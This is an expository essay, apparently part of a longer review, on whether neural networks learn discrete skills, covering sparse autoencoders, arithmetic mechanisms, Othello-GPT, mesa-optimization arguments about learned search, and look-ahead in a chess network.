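Sparse autoencoders look for parts in a network's activations instead of its gradients. An autoencoder approximates each list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its nonnegative activation, and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f_i. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token.

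Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and security flaws in code, among many others. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. The larger autoencoders contained many "dead" features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

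| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The case for treating these features as quanta is that larger dictionaries in the Claude study added features for more concepts, roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites the example of chemical elements, where a larger dictionary had features for individual elements that a smaller one lacked.

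Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show why sparse autoencoder scaling resembles the quantization model. Suppose that each concept is either present or absent, and that a single feature captures it completely. The best autoencoder with N features then learns the N most common concepts. If the frequency of the k-th most common concept is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the part of the loss that more features can remove falls as N^(−α). The mathematics is the same as in the quantization model, with features in place of quanta and a dictionary in place of a network. Measured autoencoder losses do fall approximately as power laws.

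But all three autoencoders were trained on activations from the same finished network, so the order in which they acquired concepts shows how often those concepts occur in the activations, not the order in which the language model learned them. To test the quantization model, researchers would have to compare features across models of different sizes or across checkpoints from one training run.

A feature also differs from a skill because it indicates that something is present, such as a chemical element, while a skill is a computation that improves a prediction. A skill might use dozens of features and share them with many other skills. In the Claude study, almost 300 features could be active on an average token, but the basic model assigns only one quantum to each token, so features cannot be those quanta. At best, they could be parts of highly polygenic predictions, which depend on many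 quanta.

Even the frequency of a feature is hard to define. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves found that it activates more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. The feature is much more common if every activation above zero counts than if only strong ones do, so the slope of a frequency law may depend on the threshold researchers choose.

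### Features that split

Some features in a small dictionary split into several in a larger one. If features were quanta, the larger dictionary would instead keep the old features and add rarer ones. For example, one small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* treats such cases as a challenge to the hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true features.

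*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder) reports that larger dictionaries learn some features similar to those of smaller ones and others that are entirely new, so splitting doesn't explain every feature gained as dictionaries grow. A feature for one chemical element could be new or a piece of a broader feature for chemistry.

If splitting stopped at some dictionary size, the features at that size would be the natural list, but in the Claude study the number of features in use was still growing at the largest size. Splitting also changes the frequencies. A feature active on 3 percent of tokens might become three features active on 1 percent each, so a frequency law measured on one dictionary may not hold for the next.

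An autoencoder's penalty on activity can create features that do not correspond to separate parts of the network. Suppose a network represents "red" and "square" as two directions at right angles, each with length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each needs a total activity of 2 to represent a red square. A single "red square" feature pointing halfway between them needs an activity of 1.41. If red squares are common, adding this third feature lowers the autoencoder's loss, even though the network has no third part.

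### Features that lie on a curve

Autoencoders can impose separate units on data that has none. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath tried them on points spread evenly around a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into arcs, with each feature active on its own arc. Adding more features kept lowering the loss slightly by making the arcs finer, and the improvement stopped only after dozens of features.

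Language models contain shapes of this kind, which researchers call feature manifolds. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle in a model's activations (cited in Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*).

To see how manifolds would affect large dictionaries, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath adapted Brill's model of how a network divides its capacity among clusters of data. They assumed that the loss on a manifold falls as n^(−β) when the autoencoder uses n features for it, and that the frequencies of the manifolds follow a power law with exponent α + 1, as before. The outcome depends on whether α or β is larger.

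- If β is larger, each manifold is soon good enough. The number of manifolds that the dictionary covers grows in proportion to its size, N, and the loss falls as N^(−α).
- If α is larger, it pays to keep refining the common manifolds. The number covered grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^(−β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.4 times as many manifolds. Even a single manifold can reduce the number of features an autoencoder finds. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and the rest were simple on-or-off features. An autoencoder with 100 million features discovered 3 million of them because most of its capacity went to the manifold.

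Both outcomes produce a power law in the loss, so an autoencoder's scaling law cannot show that it is learning discrete concepts one by one.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath did not settle whether autoencoders trained on language models waste capacity by dividing manifolds into small pieces, as they did not know the true frequencies or shapes of the models' features. When the points in their artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as direction, the autoencoders did not divide the manifold this way, and their loss soon stopped improving. If manifolds in language models vary similarly, autoencoders may waste little capacity on them.

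Line breaking is an example of how a curve in a model's activations can look like a set of separate features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute their lengths and add these up to count the characters in the current line. As the count rises, the activations move along a curve. Attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width and determine how much room is left.

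An autoencoder represents the same curve with a set of features, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that respond to particular locations. The ranges depend partly on the dictionary of features the autoencoder learned, while the curve and the operations on it are closer to what the model computes.

Line breaking also formed one of the groups in the 2023 gradient clustering, though in a much smaller model. It depends on several steps, even though it would be natural to call it a single skill. These are counting, finding the line width, comparing the count with the width, and determining whether the next word will fit. A model could get better at line breaking by improving any of these a little, for instance by counting more precisely, without learning anything entirely new.

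T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied a similar analysis to openly available models and also found features with hill-shaped responses to position in the line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting, so a list of skills based on such descriptions could omit counting. Model size alone did not determine how well a model placed its line breaks. The quantization model predicts that size determines performance only among models with the same architecture and training data, and these models differed in both.

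### Taking the weights apart

Activations show what a network represents, but the computation is in the weights, so *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes decomposing the weights directly. The method writes all of a network's parameters as a sum of components. It trains these components so that together they should reproduce the original network, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

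Of these methods, this one comes closest to the definition of a quantum, because each component is a piece of computation that the network needs on only some inputs. It also builds in one test for a separate skill, since switching off the components an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. In small networks built with known mechanisms, the components largely matched those mechanisms.

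The method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made it more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, the simplest kind, and trained a way to estimate which of these pieces matter for each input. During training, they scaled down the pieces estimated not to matter by random amounts, so that a piece the network relied on would not be mistaken for an unimportant one. They also tested on small networks whose parts were known.

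These methods still have to balance using few components at a time against keeping each one simple. Favoring simplicity tends to produce many small components, while favoring the use of few at a time tends to produce fewer, larger ones. Where a network's parts are clearly separate, as in the artificial tests, a wide range of settings may give the same components, but nobody knows whether that is true of a large language model.

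### Addition as a collection of heuristics

Studying a single task, such as addition, avoids some of these problems because researchers can check a proposed mechanism against every possible input. If the ability to add were one quantum, a network should contain one mechanism for it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for that mechanism in the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers short enough to be single tokens, and kept only the prompts that the models answered correctly.

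They first used activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operation to the final position. Most of the remaining computation happened in the MLP layers, the layers of individual neurons that alternate with attention. When the researchers left these components intact and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, the model retained 96 percent of its relative score for the correct answer.

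"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" traced arithmetic in language models to individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, were enough to answer arithmetic questions correctly. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for answers in that range.

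Neurons like this are each vague, but together they can produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A second neuron that favours numbers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favours the range from 140 to 165 would leave only 158. In the model, the neurons each add a little to the scores of the numbers they favour, rather than eliminating candidates in turn, and the correct answer ends up with the highest total.

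For each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues listed the prompts on which it contributed most to the right answer. They compared this list with the prompts covered by a rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". If the overlap was above 60 percent, they counted the neuron as implementing that rule. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one rule.

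That figure depends on a rather low threshold and on the list of rules, which the researchers wrote after looking at the neurons. They acknowledged that they might be imposing human categories on the model. Removing neurons is a better test. When they removed all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from several of the rules that apply to a particular prompt. Removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules had a far smaller effect.

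The rules are real in that they predict which neurons matter for which sums, but they are not separate skills as the quantization model defines them. Several rules contribute to every answer and can partly replace one another, so how much a rule helps depends on which others the network already has.

The heuristics that Pythia-6.9B uses for arithmetic at the end of training appeared gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and they accounted for most of the model's arithmetic ability throughout. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a different method came first or that a general algorithm later took over. They started from the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, so they would have missed any abrupt change before it.

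The model got sums wrong because the matching neurons raised the right answer's score less than they did on sums it got right. A shortage of heuristics covering those sums was not the cause, since incorrect answers had more matching neurons on average than correct ones.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition quite differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. The models correctly answered between 77 and 98 percent of the problems, which used numbers from 0 to 99.

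They found that a model represents a number a partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number has the coordinates

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 circle distinguishes odd from even numbers, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

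Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 places 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The line distinguishes 95 from 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, after an earlier account of how small networks learn addition modulo a fixed number.

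To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced the activations on that number with a helix fitted to the right one. The table shows how much this raised the score of the correct answer. For comparison, it also shows the effect of inserting the complete original activations for the right number, principal components (a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions as the helix), or a polynomial.

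| Task | Original activations | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect and does better than the general-purpose summary. It does worse on the other tasks, so numbers probably have some structure that the helix misses. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order has no effect, which is good evidence that the structure is in the model and isn't produced by a flexible fit.

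In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads carries the two helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into an answer. About 1 percent of the neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept roughly three quarters of its original performance.

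The main gap is that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show the central step, how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the helix for a + b. They suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate this step. They also found weaker evidence for the algorithm in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and suggested that it might be only one of several methods working together.

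### One mechanism or many

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 can be described as a heuristic, as in the first account, or as responding to one position on the circle with period 10, as in the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b, with the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that periodic features were part of the mechanism but not all of it.

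Both may therefore be right about different parts of the computation. The models represent every number in the range in the same way, and many neurons each use that representation for some of the sums. Removing the helix from GPT-J's activations does about as much damage as removing everything the model represents about the number, while removing one kind of heuristic does limited damage to some of the sums. If a quantum is a mechanism that matters for many predictions, the helix is the better candidate, though it represents numbers and does not add them.

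In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly uses separate pathways to compute 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Another works out the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

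The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as when the model predicted a year from an earlier date and a number of years. The number of skills counted therefore depends on whether they are defined by behaviour, which would separate school arithmetic from dates in a scientific text, or by mechanism, which would record one piece of addition used for both.

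All these studies cover models from 2021 to 2024 that answered small sums in a single step. Models that read each digit as a separate token, or that write out their working, could add in other ways. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the method taught in school depends on separating numbers into digits, and the models they studied don't separate numbers that way when reading them.

### Local rules in Othello

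The board game Othello has short, exact rules, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rules that a model of language would need. A player must place a piece at one end of a straight line of the opponent's pieces that has one of the player's own pieces at the other end, and the pieces in between then change colour. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, to predict legal moves from random games. Its training data contained only the sequences of moves, but other researchers could read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes.

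jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, asked how the network works this out. They found rules that apply to small parts of the board. One rule roughly says that if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is often right but sometimes wrong, for example when B4 already belonged to the other side. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

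The network also has neurons that recognise the patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 of these patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square that a player can move to. The researchers scored each neuron for both missed patterns and false alarms, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For 75 percent of the patterns, layers 4 to 6 contain a neuron that concerns a single move and scores above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that concern more than one move raises the share to 91 percent.

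The causal evidence is weaker than these detection scores. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5 percent on average. Removing one in the last layer instead raised the probability of its move by 15 percent. The researchers suggested that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games. They described their report as interim and could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

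Readers of the report disagreed about what such rules show. One pointed out that a general algorithm can look like a collection of unrelated rules when all its steps run at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the board and makes the same check at each square. If a network makes all the checks in parallel, each with its own neurons, an observer sees only many local rules. The reader proposed calling the collection an algorithm if a short description could generate all its rules.

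Another reader doubted that a more systematic method would fit in the network. Updating the board one move at a time can take up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Rules that are probably right, with later layers correcting the errors, may be close to the best this design allows. In that case, the heuristics reflect the limits of the architecture as much as any general tendency of training.

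Othello-GPT can be described as having learned either about a thousand patterns or one rule that it applies everywhere. The order of learning could help decide which count is relevant to scaling. If the patterns are separate skills, the network should learn the common ones first and take longer to learn those near the corners, which random games reach late. If it has learned a single rule, it should improve on all the patterns at about the same time.

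## What the models imply about heuristics and internal search

Counting the Othello patterns as a thousand skills or as one rule matters for an inference that people draw from the quantization model. If a network improves by adding many small skills, a capable network might be nothing more than a very large number of them. In steps, the argument is:

1. Scaling lowers the loss by adding skills to the network.
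2. Most of these skills are narrow, since each helps on only a small share of the data.
3. A capable network is therefore mostly a collection of heuristics.
4. So it does not find its answers by a general internal search.

The last two steps don't follow from the quantization model alone, because Michaud and colleagues allow a quantum to be a whole algorithm. People on both sides have tried to provide the additional support these steps need.

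### Arguments for a bag of heuristics

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay revised in November 2024, states the strongest form of the conclusion, that a network is only a bag of heuristics and that even a much more powerful network would need nothing else. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, such as a lookup from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. A network generalises when it combines them in ways that its training data never required.

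The essay connects this to scaling by suggesting that a quantum would be either a new heuristic or a new way to combine two old ones, and that larger models would be better mainly because they have more of both. Its best evidence is the work on arithmetic neurons and Othello rules. The essay predicts that deep networks will still work this way in ten years, and that they may become very useful at some things while remaining poor at others.

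Another argument for heuristics over internal search is that a language model has limited computation for each token. It produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, with a fixed number of layers and fixed memory for intermediate results. A search that compares many candidates has to compute and store something for each of them, which leaves less room for other work. Training improves predictions within these limits, and a rule that goes straight from the input to a good answer will often need less computation and memory than a search. The argument is weakest for tasks with few regularities, such as finding a way through random mazes, where no shortcut may exist.

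### Arguments for internal search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that training could produce internal search instead, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. They argued that training tends to find simple solutions, and that a search procedure can encode complicated behaviour very compactly.

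One example is a network that has to find its way through a single long maze. It could store every turn, which would take 10,000 bits for a maze with 10,000 junctions and two choices at each. A general procedure for solving mazes might be much shorter, and its length wouldn't grow with the maze. A training method that strongly favors short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves every maze, even though it was trained on only one.

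A simple formula expresses a related argument, about variety. Suppose a network faces N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can supply P bits of selection in total, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the possible responses. It can spend them on rules for particular situations or on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the network runs. If building that search costs f(x) bits, the total available in each situation is

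(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100,000 and each bit of search takes 1,000 bits to build. Using all of P for rules gives 100,000/N bits per situation, while using it all for search gives 100 bits, whatever N is. Rules are far better with 10 situations, where they give 10,000 bits per situation, but far worse with a million, where they give only 0.1. The two are equal at 1,000 situations.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that every situation needs its own response. In language, one rule of grammar helps with millions of sentences, so there are far fewer truly separate situations than sentences. Hubinger and colleagues called the formula a toy model with questionable simplifications. They also thought that most networks of the time would be collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it once. They suggested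 that a penalty on running time would favour rules worked out in advance, during training.

They gave another reason that applies particularly to language models. People plan, and they write most of the text that these models learn to predict. A network that predicts what a planner will do next may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for other purposes.

### Search that makes its own heuristics

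Efficient search depends on heuristics, though both sides of this debate can make the two sound like alternatives. johnswentworth describes a general way of producing heuristics, called problem relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the original one.

If one ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate. A search can use that length to decide which squares to explore first. The estimate works for any start and exit, so it depends on the kind of environment but hardly at all on the goal. A network that learned many such estimates would contain many heuristics, and each could be part of a search.

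A search routine that accepts any goal can call itself to solve subgoals. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. johnswentworth expects training to favour such a routine because it would be compact and serve many purposes.

Ivan Vendrov had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. In a comment on the essay, Vendrov agreed that general ways of generating heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses distance estimates of this kind. But Vendrov wrote that the advantage of a routine that calls itself applies only to recurrent networks, not to transformers, which cannot run the same layers again within a pass.

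Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness. Training commonly penalises large weights, which is not the same as penalising long descriptions. And if training strongly favoured compact solutions, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. According to Vendrov, they managed a factor of about 2 before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even a factor of 2 would mean a great deal of unused freedom. Some of that freedom might also lie in combinations of parameters, in which case developers could not exploit it by deleting parameters one at a time.

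This 2022 exchange uses rough numbers, but it shows that the disagreement depends mainly on which kind of simplicity training favours. A short program can take far longer to run than a long list of rules takes to apply. Search therefore has an advantage if training favours short programs, but rules often have the advantage if it favours good answers from a fixed number of layers. Neither argument shows which effect is stronger in a real network, and the answer probably varies from task to task.

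### Narrow in use or narrow in content

The premise that scaling adds skills is uncertain. If Liu's superposition account is right, a larger network could get better at many things without learning any new skills.

A skill can be narrow in use, because few predictions need it, or narrow in content, because it is a rule that works only in particular cases. It can be narrow in one sense without being narrow in the other. The premise that most skills are narrow doesn't distinguish between these senses, and the quantization model describes only how often skills are needed.

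| | Rule for particular cases | General procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Used often | Putting a comma after "However" | Continuing a repeated sequence |
| Used rarely | Forming the plural of one unusual noun | Finding the shortest route on a map |

A count of quanta does not distinguish among the four. Suppose a network has a million quanta, of which 999,999 are facts and local rules and the remaining one is a search routine that can use all the others. Calling this network a collection of heuristics would correctly describe almost all of its quanta but would be misleading about what it can do.

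*The Heuristics Hypothesis* largely concedes this. It allows that language models may plan or search, and holds that heuristics would then carry out the planning. But that makes the claim much weaker than it first appears, because with a large enough bag of heuristics, one can break any computation into simple functions. Even a chess program's search consists of elementary operations on a processor. The essay admits that some versions of its hypothesis are unfalsifiable for this reason. Researchers could test its further claim that people will be able to understand the pieces.

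The essay also warns that simple rules are easier to find than complicated structures, so the evidence collected so far is likely to contain too many of them. For example, a study that finds a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does not rule out a more general mechanism in the same model.

### A skill used on one token in a million

Even a correct account of where the loss comes from could give a poor idea of what a network can do. For example, a search routine might help on only one token in a million, raising the probability of the right answer there from 0.6 percent to 90 percent. This would cut the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, but the average loss by only 0.000005 nats. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the size of a model with 1.5 billion parameters lowers the average loss about 24,000 times as much.

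Suppose the model performs long tasks that need this routine. Each task takes 20,000 tokens, ten of which are decisions about what to try next. If a task succeeds only when all ten are right, and the errors are independent, the model succeeds 35 percent of the time with the routine and almost never without it. The result therefore depends on decisions that make up only 0.05 percent of the tokens in each task and a far smaller share of the training data.

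The example is deliberately extreme, since real tasks usually allow some mistakes. But how often a skill appears in training text depends on what people happened to write, so a rare skill can still be important for what people later ask the model to do. Even if search accounts for almost none of the loss, it doesn't follow that search accounts for almost none of the capability, though that may turn out to be true of actual networks.

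### What happens to the curve when skills are missing

Even if a network could never learn to search, its loss could still follow the usual scaling curve. Michaud's essay of January 2026 explains that a network that misses one quantum in every M has a higher loss floor but the same scaling exponent.

To see why, suppose that a network can never learn quanta M, 2M, 3M and so on, but learns the others in order. As before, p_k is the use frequency of the k-th quantum, and learning a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that use it from b to a. Since p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), multiplying the rank by M multiplies the frequency by M^(−(α+1)). The missing quanta therefore have a combined frequency of

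p_M + p_2M + p_3M + … = M^(−(α+1)) · (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + …) = M^(−(α+1))

The last step uses the fact that all the frequencies add up to 1. This part of the loss never goes away. When the network has reached rank n, it has still to learn all the later quanta except the ones it will always lack, which for large n is a share 1 − 1/M of the usual tail. The loss is then

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·M^(−(α+1)) + (1 − 1/M)·(b − a)/(α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

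The middle term doesn't depend on n, so it adds to the floor. The last term still falls as n^(−α). The number of quanta the network has learned is (1 − 1/M)·n, which is proportional to n, so the exponents for parameters and data don't change. The table gives the result for α = 0.5 when each quantum is worth 2 nats.

| Missing quanta | Predictions affected | Rise in the floor | Exponent α_N |
|---|---|---|---|
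| None | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.002 nats | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.2% | 0.06 nats | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 35% | 0.7 nats | 0.5 |

The effect on the floor is small because this pattern leaves the most common quanta in place. If each quantum were instead missing at random with probability 1/M, the expected rise would be (b − a)/M, or 0.2 nats in the third row, and the exponent would still be the same.

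The higher floor would reveal that something is missing if we knew how unpredictable text really is. Nobody does, so we can't separate a fitted floor into true randomness and what the network can never learn. The fits are also too imprecise to show a rise of 0.06 nats, since the two SoftQ fits disagreed about the floor by more than 2 nats.

The result holds only if the missing quanta make up the same share of the list at every rank. If the share that a network can learn shrinks with rank k as k^(−γ), with γ below 1, the loss approaches its higher floor with an exponent of (α + γ)/(1 − γ) in the number of quanta learned. For α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the exponent is about 0.88, so the network that misses more of the list appears to improve faster. An observer couldn't distinguish it from a network that had learned everything on a list with different frequencies.

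Two networks could therefore have parallel scaling curves even if one had learned every skill that involves search and the other had learned none, provided these skills were spread evenly through the list. The argument by Merrill and colleagues about Olmo Hybrid has a similar consequence, since tasks that an architecture cannot express change the height of its curve but not its exponent. We can therefore use a scaling curve to learn about how often skills are useful and how hard they are to learn, but not whether they are lookups, algorithms or searches.

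### Late because rare, or late because hard

The basic model assumes that all skills are equally hard, so networks learn them in order of frequency and the last skills learned are the least used. People may therefore expect the skills that large networks add to be narrow. The order can change when difficulty varies. In the formula of Minniti and colleagues, learning time is proportional to κ/p, where κ is a skill's difficulty given what the network already knows and p is how frequently the skill is used.

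If a procedure needed on one token in a thousand is 10,000 times as hard to learn as a fact needed on one token in ten million, the two have the same κ/p and are learned at the same time. If each cuts the loss by half a nat where it applies, the fact lowers the average loss by 0.00000005 nats and the procedure lowers it by 0.0005. The last things a large network learns may therefore include mechanisms that it uses often.

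Internal search could plausibly belong to this group. A search has to propose options, predict where each leads, evaluate the results and choose, and having only some of these parts may be of little use. Hubinger and colleagues raised this as a question of reachability. Gradient descent moves by small improvements, so it may fail to find a procedure that helps only when most of it is in place. For example, networks learned the 16-bit parity task only when their training also included its simpler parts. A network might also learn a shortcut instead, as some networks in the NAND experiments appeared to do.

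Michaud (2026) guesses that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, adds more of the rare, narrow mechanisms, while reinforcement learning adds more of the widely used ones that are hard to learn. One reason this might be true is that predicting text rewards knowing each obscure fact in proportion to how often it comes up, whereas training on the outcome of long tasks rewards skills that decide success in many of them, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach.

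Higher scores after reinforcement learning would not confirm the guess, because the training might only make a model use existing mechanisms more often. To test it, researchers could compare a model before and after the training, look for new mechanisms, and measure how many different tasks the model does worse on when they remove each one. They would also have to show that longer pretraining doesn't produce the same mechanisms.

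### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-studied candidate for search within a forward pass comes from chess. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with an ordinary search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move from the current position in one forward pass, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

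The network represents each square of the board separately, much as a language model represents tokens, so the researchers could see where it stores information. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 before it plays the knight move.

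Three kinds of evidence suggest that it does.

- Replacing the activations on the third move's destination square with those from a slightly altered position made the right first move much less likely. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For each puzzle, the largest effect from any unrelated square was much smaller on average.
- One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in that head to zero was enough, in more than a tenth of the puzzles, to cut a probability of 50 percent to about 18 percent or less. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the head did less damage.
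- A simple probe could read the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, it managed 15 percent.

The network evidently does more than apply rules about the current position. But search requires comparing candidate moves as well as looking ahead along one line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network makes such comparisons. They also selected positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, and they could not say exactly how the mechanism works.

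A later study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), came closer to testing whether the network compares lines of play. It used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each leading to its own continuation, where the network gave the two moves roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square of the third move in one continuation often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it weighs the two lines against each other.

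Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. The same attention head appeared to carry information back from these later moves, which suggests that one mechanism works at several distances. But the results depended heavily on the type of position. The head mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, and more in positions that led to checkmate. Cruz could not rule out that the network recognises sophisticated patterns of moves instead of planning. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* raises the same doubt about the original finding.

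### When heuristics override look-ahead

Finding a look-ahead mechanism in a network doesn't show that the mechanism controls what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to each intermediate layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

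The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square mattered as before, and a probe could decode the move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. But 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved giving up material, and in 68 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions.

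To test whether this preference was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than recover answers the network had already found.

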